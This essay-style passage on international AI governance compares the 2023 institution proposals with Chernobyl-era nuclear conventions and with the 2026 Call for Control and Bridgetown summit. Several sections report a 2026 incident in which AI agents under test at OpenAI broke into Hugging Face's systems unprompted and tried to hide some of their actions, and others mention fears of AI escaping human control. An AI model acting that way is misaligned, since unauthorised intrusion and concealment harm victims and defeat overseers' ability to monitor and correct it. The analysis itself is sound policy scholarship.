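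Rivalry is a more serious explanation, although it did not prevent the creation of the IAEA. Governments approved the agency's statute on 23 October 1956, the day the Hungarian uprising against Soviet control began, and both superpowers joined. They could cooperate because both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. An AI agency would have had to start by inspecting today's two rivals themselves, so their competition is a bigger obstacle than the superpowers' rivalry was in 1956.

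Competition can also produce institutions. The United States and China set out opposing approaches at the UN's Global Dialogue a week before the signing in Shanghai, and analysts quoted by The Next Web describe WAICO as a home for developing countries outside Western frameworks. But rivalry does seem to prevent a common body that includes both powers.

Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with AI. In August 2025, talks on a plastics treaty collapsed for the second time, and Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that the researchers Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater see "institutional paralysis" across environmental agreements, with many meetings and little effect. That makes the failure of AI treaties less surprising. The high seas treaty is an exception. Governments adopted it in 2023 after almost two decades of talks, and it came into force in January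 2026.

### What so few cases can settle

Two of the six explanations, combined and slightly adjusted, fit most of the record. A body started work if it could do its job without the consent of the states that host frontier developers and if someone had committed to opening it by a set date. The UN panel, the International AI Safety Report and WAICO met both conditions, while the inspection agency and the compute cap met neither. The Council of Europe's convention can operate without the United States or China, but no parliament has a deadline for ratifying it, and it is still awaiting ratifications.

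Such a rule is easy to find once the outcomes are known, because six conditions that can each be present or absent make 2^6 = 64 possible combinations, and there are fewer than a dozen bodies to compare. Several conditions also occur together. The agency and the cap both threatened sovereignty, depended on verification and lacked a sponsor, so their failure cannot show which of the three was decisive.

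The cases also influenced each other. The Advisory Body recommended that governments watch for new dangers through the panel before deciding on an agency, so the panel's progress may be part of the reason the agency stalled. The IAEA, CERN and the IPCC are familiar because they succeeded. A fair test would have to include forgotten failures too, perhaps by starting with the 49 proposals collected in *International AI Institutions* and following each one for a decade or more.

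For now, I would put most weight on the need for the frontier states' consent, because this explanation rests on a mechanism rather than a count of cases. Inspectors cannot inspect American companies if the United States keeps them out, but scientists can still read the companies' published papers.

### Do scientific panels lead to treaties?

Governments can write a treaty without a panel. They signed the acid rain and ozone conventions without an intergovernmental assessment like the IPCC's. The three expert panels on ozone came afterwards, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the main biodiversity panel dates from 2012, two decades after the biodiversity convention. Climate is the one case here where the panel clearly came first. The IPCC published its first report in August 1990, and governments signed a framework convention in June 1992.

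The IPCC helped the climate negotiations in two ways, both of which depended on governments being members. Jean Ripert, who chaired them, told Agrawala that the panel had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. The panel also gave officials a place to start, in its working group on policy responses, one of three. After a proposal from Malta, that group's remit also covered legal instruments and elements of a possible convention. *Origin and Design* describes the group as a place for preliminary negotiations when no other existed.

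The UN panel on AI has no government delegates, and its mandate rules out prescribing policy. In that respect it looks more like the bodies the IPCC superseded than the IPCC itself. In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, and warned of warming greater than any in human history. The US Department of Energy objected to using their report as grounds for a convention because government officials had not prepared it. Three international organisations then set up an advisory group of six experts. The group had "no money and no muscle", as one member, Bert Bolin, later recalled, and it faded away after 1990.

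The AI panel is in a stronger position, with 40 members and a mandate from the General Assembly, but an American official could still raise the same objection the Department of Energy did. The panel's independence let it respond quickly to the Hugging Face incident, but may also make its reports less useful as the basis for a treaty. The Global Dialogue could give the panel the contact with governments that it lacks, but the Dialogue meets for only two days a year.

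### A first step or a way to postpone

According to Agrawala, the White House backed the IPCC because it could put off expensive measures by asking for more study, while the EPA and the State Department backed it because the process would make a convention more feasible. EDF, an American environmental group that was pressing for action at the time, describes the panel as something the US government could support "as a first step". According to a chronology published by Open Philanthropy, governments also supported the panel partly to regain control over the scientific process. The United States went on to chair the working group on policy responses, and reportedly used that position to argue that there was no urgency.

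Whether the delay was worth it depends on what counts as success. A convention came only four years after the panel's founding, but it set no binding limits on emissions, although a 1988 conference in Toronto had called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide by 2005. *International Cooperation*, a history by the American Institute of Physics, credits the IPCC's increasingly firm findings with driving the pledges that nearly all governments made in Paris in 2015. Those pledges came 27 years after the panel's founding and were still too small.

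The climate convention came four years after the IPCC, and AI leaves less room for such a schedule. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 6^4, or about 1,300, over four years, and a compute threshold chosen at the start would be useless.

The panel probably did not displace a treaty that was about to happen, although the charge of postponement assumes that it did. Tolba wanted a climate convention in 1985, but too few governments supported him, and even fewer supported the AI agency in 2024. The damage, if any, came from treating assessment as a reason to put off drafting. Governments could have worked on both at once, as the IPCC's members did when they discussed the elements of a convention before their first report was finished.

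Since then the panel has given supporters of a treaty better arguments. Its September brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security, because a local failure can spread across borders (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, press release). In the same week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The two came out too close together for the brief to have influenced the call much. Tolba had no such group of governments in 1985, and the panel's findings are more likely to strengthen an existing group than to create one.

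## What the crisis of 2026 made of the 2023 proposals

In a crisis, governments often take up whatever proposal is ready. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what people do at such moments depends on "the ideas that are lying around", and Kingdon's work on policy windows leads to much the same conclusion. For international AI institutions, the first serious test of this idea came in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. By September, dozens of leaders wanted some form of international oversight, which gave the 2023 proposals a second chance.

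### The conventions that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries, which found out two days later when workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. On 26 September, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions.

Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must inform other countries if an accident could send dangerous amounts of radiation across a border. It has to give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then the data its neighbours need to protect people. The second convention, on assistance, covers how a state asks for help, who directs the foreign teams and who pays for them.

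Government experts drafted both texts in about four weeks that summer. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents across borders in 1985. These covered most of the practical questions, such as which events a country should report and what it should tell its neighbours, so the experts in 1986 mainly had to make the guidance binding.

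The conventions were also easy to bring into force, because each needed the consent of only three states. The notification convention took effect on 27 October, a month after its adoption. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by comparison, needs five ratifications and then a three-month wait.

Binding rules on how to build and run reactors were not ready. The IAEA had safety standards, but governments treated them as advice, and many did not want an international body to judge their power stations. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and even that relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, without inspectors.

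Preparation was only one reason governments agreed so quickly in 1986. The G7 leaders called for a notification agreement nine days after the explosion, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed one the following week. Notifying neighbours of an accident also demands far less of a government than rebuilding its reactors. American officials had prepared the Baruch Plan in detail, but the Soviet Union still rejected it. A ready text can probably speed up an agreement that the main powers already want, but there is little sign that it can make them want one.

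### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, was looking for allies by mid-September, after people inside AI companies publicly warned about the pace of development. He argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how he recruited other leaders by text message. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, replied within ten minutes that his country would join.

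On 21 September Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
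3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The leaders committed to very little. "Explore" leaves open whether the institution will exist, and "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. They did not define the capability thresholds. In their first request, they asked companies to include "mandatory" testing but did not say who would make it mandatory. Stubb was somewhat firmer in the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he urged UN members to act so that the world would have institutions able to do these things.

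At its launch the Call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The others included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Later counts are higher because the Call stayed open to new signatures. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, and Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gives 32 by 20 November. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports 22 countries on the first day, probably from counting signatories instead of countries.

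The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list that Stanciuc saw on 22 September. Some of them had plans of their own. France had asked the Security Council to discuss AI, and later launched the Paris Call. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. In November Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other. Their agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has no legal force.

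Together the signatories are a large market for AI, but the leading American and Chinese developers are all based in countries that did not sign at the launch. An institution that the signatories founded alone could write standards and compare incident reports, but it would need American consent to enter OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

### The United States and China

In New York on 22 September, the day after the Call appeared, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts. China, by contrast, was not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though it had not signed the Call.

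In 2023 a sceptical government could point out that the gravest harms were hypothetical. By September 2026 there had been a real incident in which both the developer and the victim were identified, yet the United States was no more willing to accept international control. A lack of evidence of danger does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

The Security Council held its briefing on 23 September. Yoshua Bengio was to speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face (The Brussels Times, *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). The briefing came amid warnings that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports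 that Altman and Amodei both considered voluntary restraint by companies insufficient, and that Amodei wanted enforceable global frameworks.

According to Aguirre's summary, the three executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. This was much less than the authority OpenAI's founders had described in 2023. Six days after the briefing, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House accord.

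The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, which no AI summit can do. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so the briefing could draw more attention to AI without bringing binding rules much closer.

After a summit in September, the United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI,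 but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

The incident channel is the nearest thing in 2026 to the notification convention of 1986, and it includes the two countries that matter most. But because it is bilateral, it would give Kenya no right to any information if an American or Chinese system caused damage there.

These talks suggest that Trump objected to international control, not to every agreement with a rival. This is mixed news for supporters of the 2023 proposals, because the two governments were willing to discuss some of the dangers those proposals addressed, but nobody at the talks was proposing an agency, a licence or a shared laboratory.

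### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The summit left out military AI, and the organisers did not plan to negotiate a text.

Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which he wanted them to develop within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its intended contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that need it. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should also agree on common methods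 to "evaluate and verify" risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described this as a framework that countries could use to build up their own safety work. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. It could still be the outline of an inspection agency, but if Gill's description holds, it will resemble the voluntary guidance that the IAEA published before Chernobyl more than the conventions that came afterwards. The framework would still be useful preparation, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect a developer.

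Many of the governments in Bridgetown had a more immediate problem. Gill pointed out that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents while low-income countries have six, so a country could receive a warning but have nobody to act on it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, and that the summit closed with an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in the global South.

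When asked, Mottley said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. She also thought a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A country can write terms like these into its contracts and laws without waiting for a treaty, though a small country has little bargaining power by itself.

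### The Call beside the designs of 2023

Most of what the leaders asked for in September had a counterpart among the 2023 proposals, usually with stronger powers.

| Function | In the Call for Control | Closest design of 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies arrange tests and admit independent evaluators | OpenAI's authority, which could test systems and require audits | No international tester |
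| Standards | Governments coordinate them, and a new institution might set them | Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Very little |
| Incident reports | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Database of the Global AI Observatory (Mulgan and co-authors) | A narrower range of incidents |
| Access | Every region gets expertise and trusted evaluation | Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Help with testing instead of shared AI systems |
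| Verification | A new institution might enable it | OpenAI's authority | No stated right to inspect |
| Response to thresholds | States meet | OpenAI's authority, which would supervise projects above a threshold | A meeting instead of supervision |
| Limits on training | None | Miotti's cap, the licences of Trager and colleagues, and the MAGIC monopoly | Left out |

The resemblance doesn't show that the leaders borrowed from these designs. Anyone who takes the IAEA as a model will think of standards and verification, and "capability thresholds" was a common term by 2026, partly because of the company commitments made in Seoul. The Call cites no proposal from 2023, and its signatories welcome only "recently launched initiatives", which they don't name.

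The UN Advisory Body's 2024 list of possible functions for an agency is a closer match, and also covers standards, verification and emergencies. That list was a response to Guterres's 2023 idea, so the debate of that year may have reached the Call indirectly. Bengio, a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues and co-chair of the UN panel, is another possible link. The panel's warning came out on the same day as the Call. Neither connection is evidence that Støre's or Stubb's staff used the earlier work.

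The most interesting possible borrowing is Carney's proposal, reported by Zeff and colleagues, for a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. In *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers to the world's financial system. Carney may have taken the name from them, but he chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018 and could easily have thought of it himself. A memo or an adviser's account could settle where he got it. Judging by the published evidence, the Call did not borrow from any particular 2023 design.

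The nuclear comparison was as popular as ever. Five days before the Call appeared, a candidate to succeed Guterres said that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). This general idea, the least developed part of the 2023 debate, was probably what the leaders took from it.

### Six requirements for a usable proposal

The Chernobyl conventions suggest what a proposal needs if governments are to use it in a hurry:

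- **Legal text** that diplomats can amend, so that they do not begin with a blank page.
- **A trigger**, meaning a clear rule for when the duties apply.
- **A budget**, or an existing organisation that can absorb the cost.
- **A host** to provide offices, staff and a place to meet.
- **A verification method**, if parties have a reason to cheat.
- **A sponsor**, meaning a government that will present the text and work for its adoption.

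The IAEA's guidelines did well on this test. They defined the events to report, and their wording was close enough to legal text that experts could convert it in weeks. The IAEA served as host and supplied the staff. Verification mattered less than it would for a limit on weapons, because neighbouring countries can measure fallout themselves. Sponsors came forward within three weeks of the explosion.

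The next table grades the main AI proposals as they stood at the end of 2023.

| Proposal | Legal text | Trigger | Budget | Host | Verification | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (Suleyman and Schmidt) | No | Not needed | No | Yes, for the Bletchley report | Not needed | Yes: Britain |
| Inspection agency (OpenAI's founders) | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
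| Compute cap (Miotti) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | No | Not needed | No | No | Not needed | No |
| Open computing centre (LAION) | No | Not needed | No | No | Not needed | No |
| European laboratory (CLAIRE and euRobotics) | No | Not needed | Yes | No | Not needed | No |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |

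Some of these grades need explaining. OpenAI's founders only outlined a threshold and a verification method. The kind of audit Trager and colleagues wanted can show that a national regulator enforces its rules, but it cannot rule out secret training. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral host country such as Singapore, but that doesn't show Singapore would agree.

Sponsorship separates success from failure better than any other column, although a cheap proposal that threatens nobody will find a sponsor more easily. Legal text was less important. Miotti's treaty had the most developed text but made no progress with governments, while the scientific panel succeeded without any.

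By 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty had a trigger and a monitoring scheme, but no state supported it. The Call for Control had two active sponsors and soon gained the support of more than 30 states, but it had no legal text, defined trigger, budget, host or verification method. The two could not simply be combined, because the institute wanted to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas the leaders who signed the Call wanted to manage the risks and keep the benefits. In September, the Call's sponsors therefore had no ready text for the institution they had in mind.

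Progress since then has been slow as a result. By early December 2026, almost as much time had passed since the incident as between Chernobyl and the two conventions, and no government had published a draft. Norway has kept working on the subject and will make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). That gives the proposal a sponsor besides Guterres, though in a regional forum rather than a treaty conference.

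Friedman's idea fits some of what happened in 2026. The UN panel responded quickly to the incident because it was already at work and could write short briefs. In September, the White House reused its existing model for voluntary commitments. In both cases, having something that already worked helped more than having a good plan on paper.

### What has aged since 2023

The compute numbers are the most outdated part of the proposals, because training has become more efficient. This is a bigger problem for a treaty built around a fixed cap than for Trager and colleagues' scheme, whose number was only an example.

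The timing of the checks is a less obvious problem. Much of the debate in 2023 was about what a developer should prove before releasing a model. OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and testing, before release, so a pre-deployment test could have come too late. The break-in could even have happened during such a test. The leaders who signed the Call still asked for "pre-deployment testing". A rule written for the events of 2026 would also cover how a company isolates its tests and what its models may do inside the company. Trager and colleagues proposed licences for training, which Aguirre demanded again in September. These licences come early enough in principle, provided that the regulator checks the company's security as well as the size of the model.

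Trager and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues, had counted on American cooperation. Few people in 2023 seem to have designed an institution for a world in which the US government rejected international oversight while most leading developers were still American.

Using market access to enforce rules has held up better, because importing countries can do it without American consent. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to sell in a market. Aguirre wants countries to exclude developers that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Both ideas resemble the import restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed, though those would have applied to countries rather than single companies. But a country that shuts out a developer also loses access to that developer's models. The EU could still credibly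 threaten to do it, but Barbados would need many partners to do the same.

Incident reporting has aged best of all. It received little attention in 2023, when there were few serious incidents to report. It has since appeared in the Call, in Guterres's appeal and in the talks between the United States and China. It also resembles the part of nuclear policy that governments were able to settle in five months. Applying the six requirements to it gives a fairly encouraging result:

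| Requirement | State of incident reporting in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal text | No international draft from a government, but laws in the EU and California to copy from |
| Trigger | Partly: the OECD has common categories, but states have not agreed which incidents they must report |
| Budget | None, though the cost would be small |
| Host | Undecided; the OECD and the UN are candidates |
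| Verification | Partly: victims and outside researchers can expose some unreported incidents |
| Sponsor | Norway and Finland, for sharing reports of serious incidents |

Verification is weaker here than it was for Chernobyl. Neighbouring countries can detect radiation even if a government doesn't admit to an accident, but a company or its AI agents can break into a foreign system without the victim noticing. The agents in OpenAI's tests had also tried to hide some of what they did. A duty to report would therefore achieve little unless developers also had a duty to monitor their own systems.

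### Preparing for the last crisis

Some people will doubt that governments should prepare detailed plans at all, because the next crisis may be nothing like the last. The 2023 proposals illustrate the risk. Several assumed that the danger would come from one very large model, built in a single very large data centre and then released by a company. A treaty based on that assumption would have let inspectors monitor OpenAI's chips closely in July 2026 but given them little reason to examine how it ran its tests. Worse, governments that had spent years negotiating the treaty might have been reluctant to reopen it.

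The objection is right about plans that depend on a particular technology, but the history of the Chernobyl conventions suggests that other plans last longer. The IAEA developed its guidelines after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, which released little radiation and contaminated no other country. Chernobyl was a far worse accident at a different kind of reactor under a different political system. The guidelines were still useful because whom to warn and how to send help did not depend on the reactor.

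Much the same is probably true of AI. Whatever kind of model causes the next incident, a draft can settle which office in each country receives a warning, how soon the warning must arrive, how investigators protect trade secrets and who pays for foreign help. The parts that change quickly, such as compute thresholds and lists of dangerous abilities, can go into an annex that the parties update separately. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works similarly. If its parties cannot agree unanimously, a large enough majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party without new ratification.

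This answers the worry about outdated details. A harder problem is that the plan that is ready may be the easy one, and governments that adopt it may feel they have dealt with the crisis. After Chernobyl, governments agreed within months to tell each other about accidents, but took another eight years to adopt a convention on preventing them.
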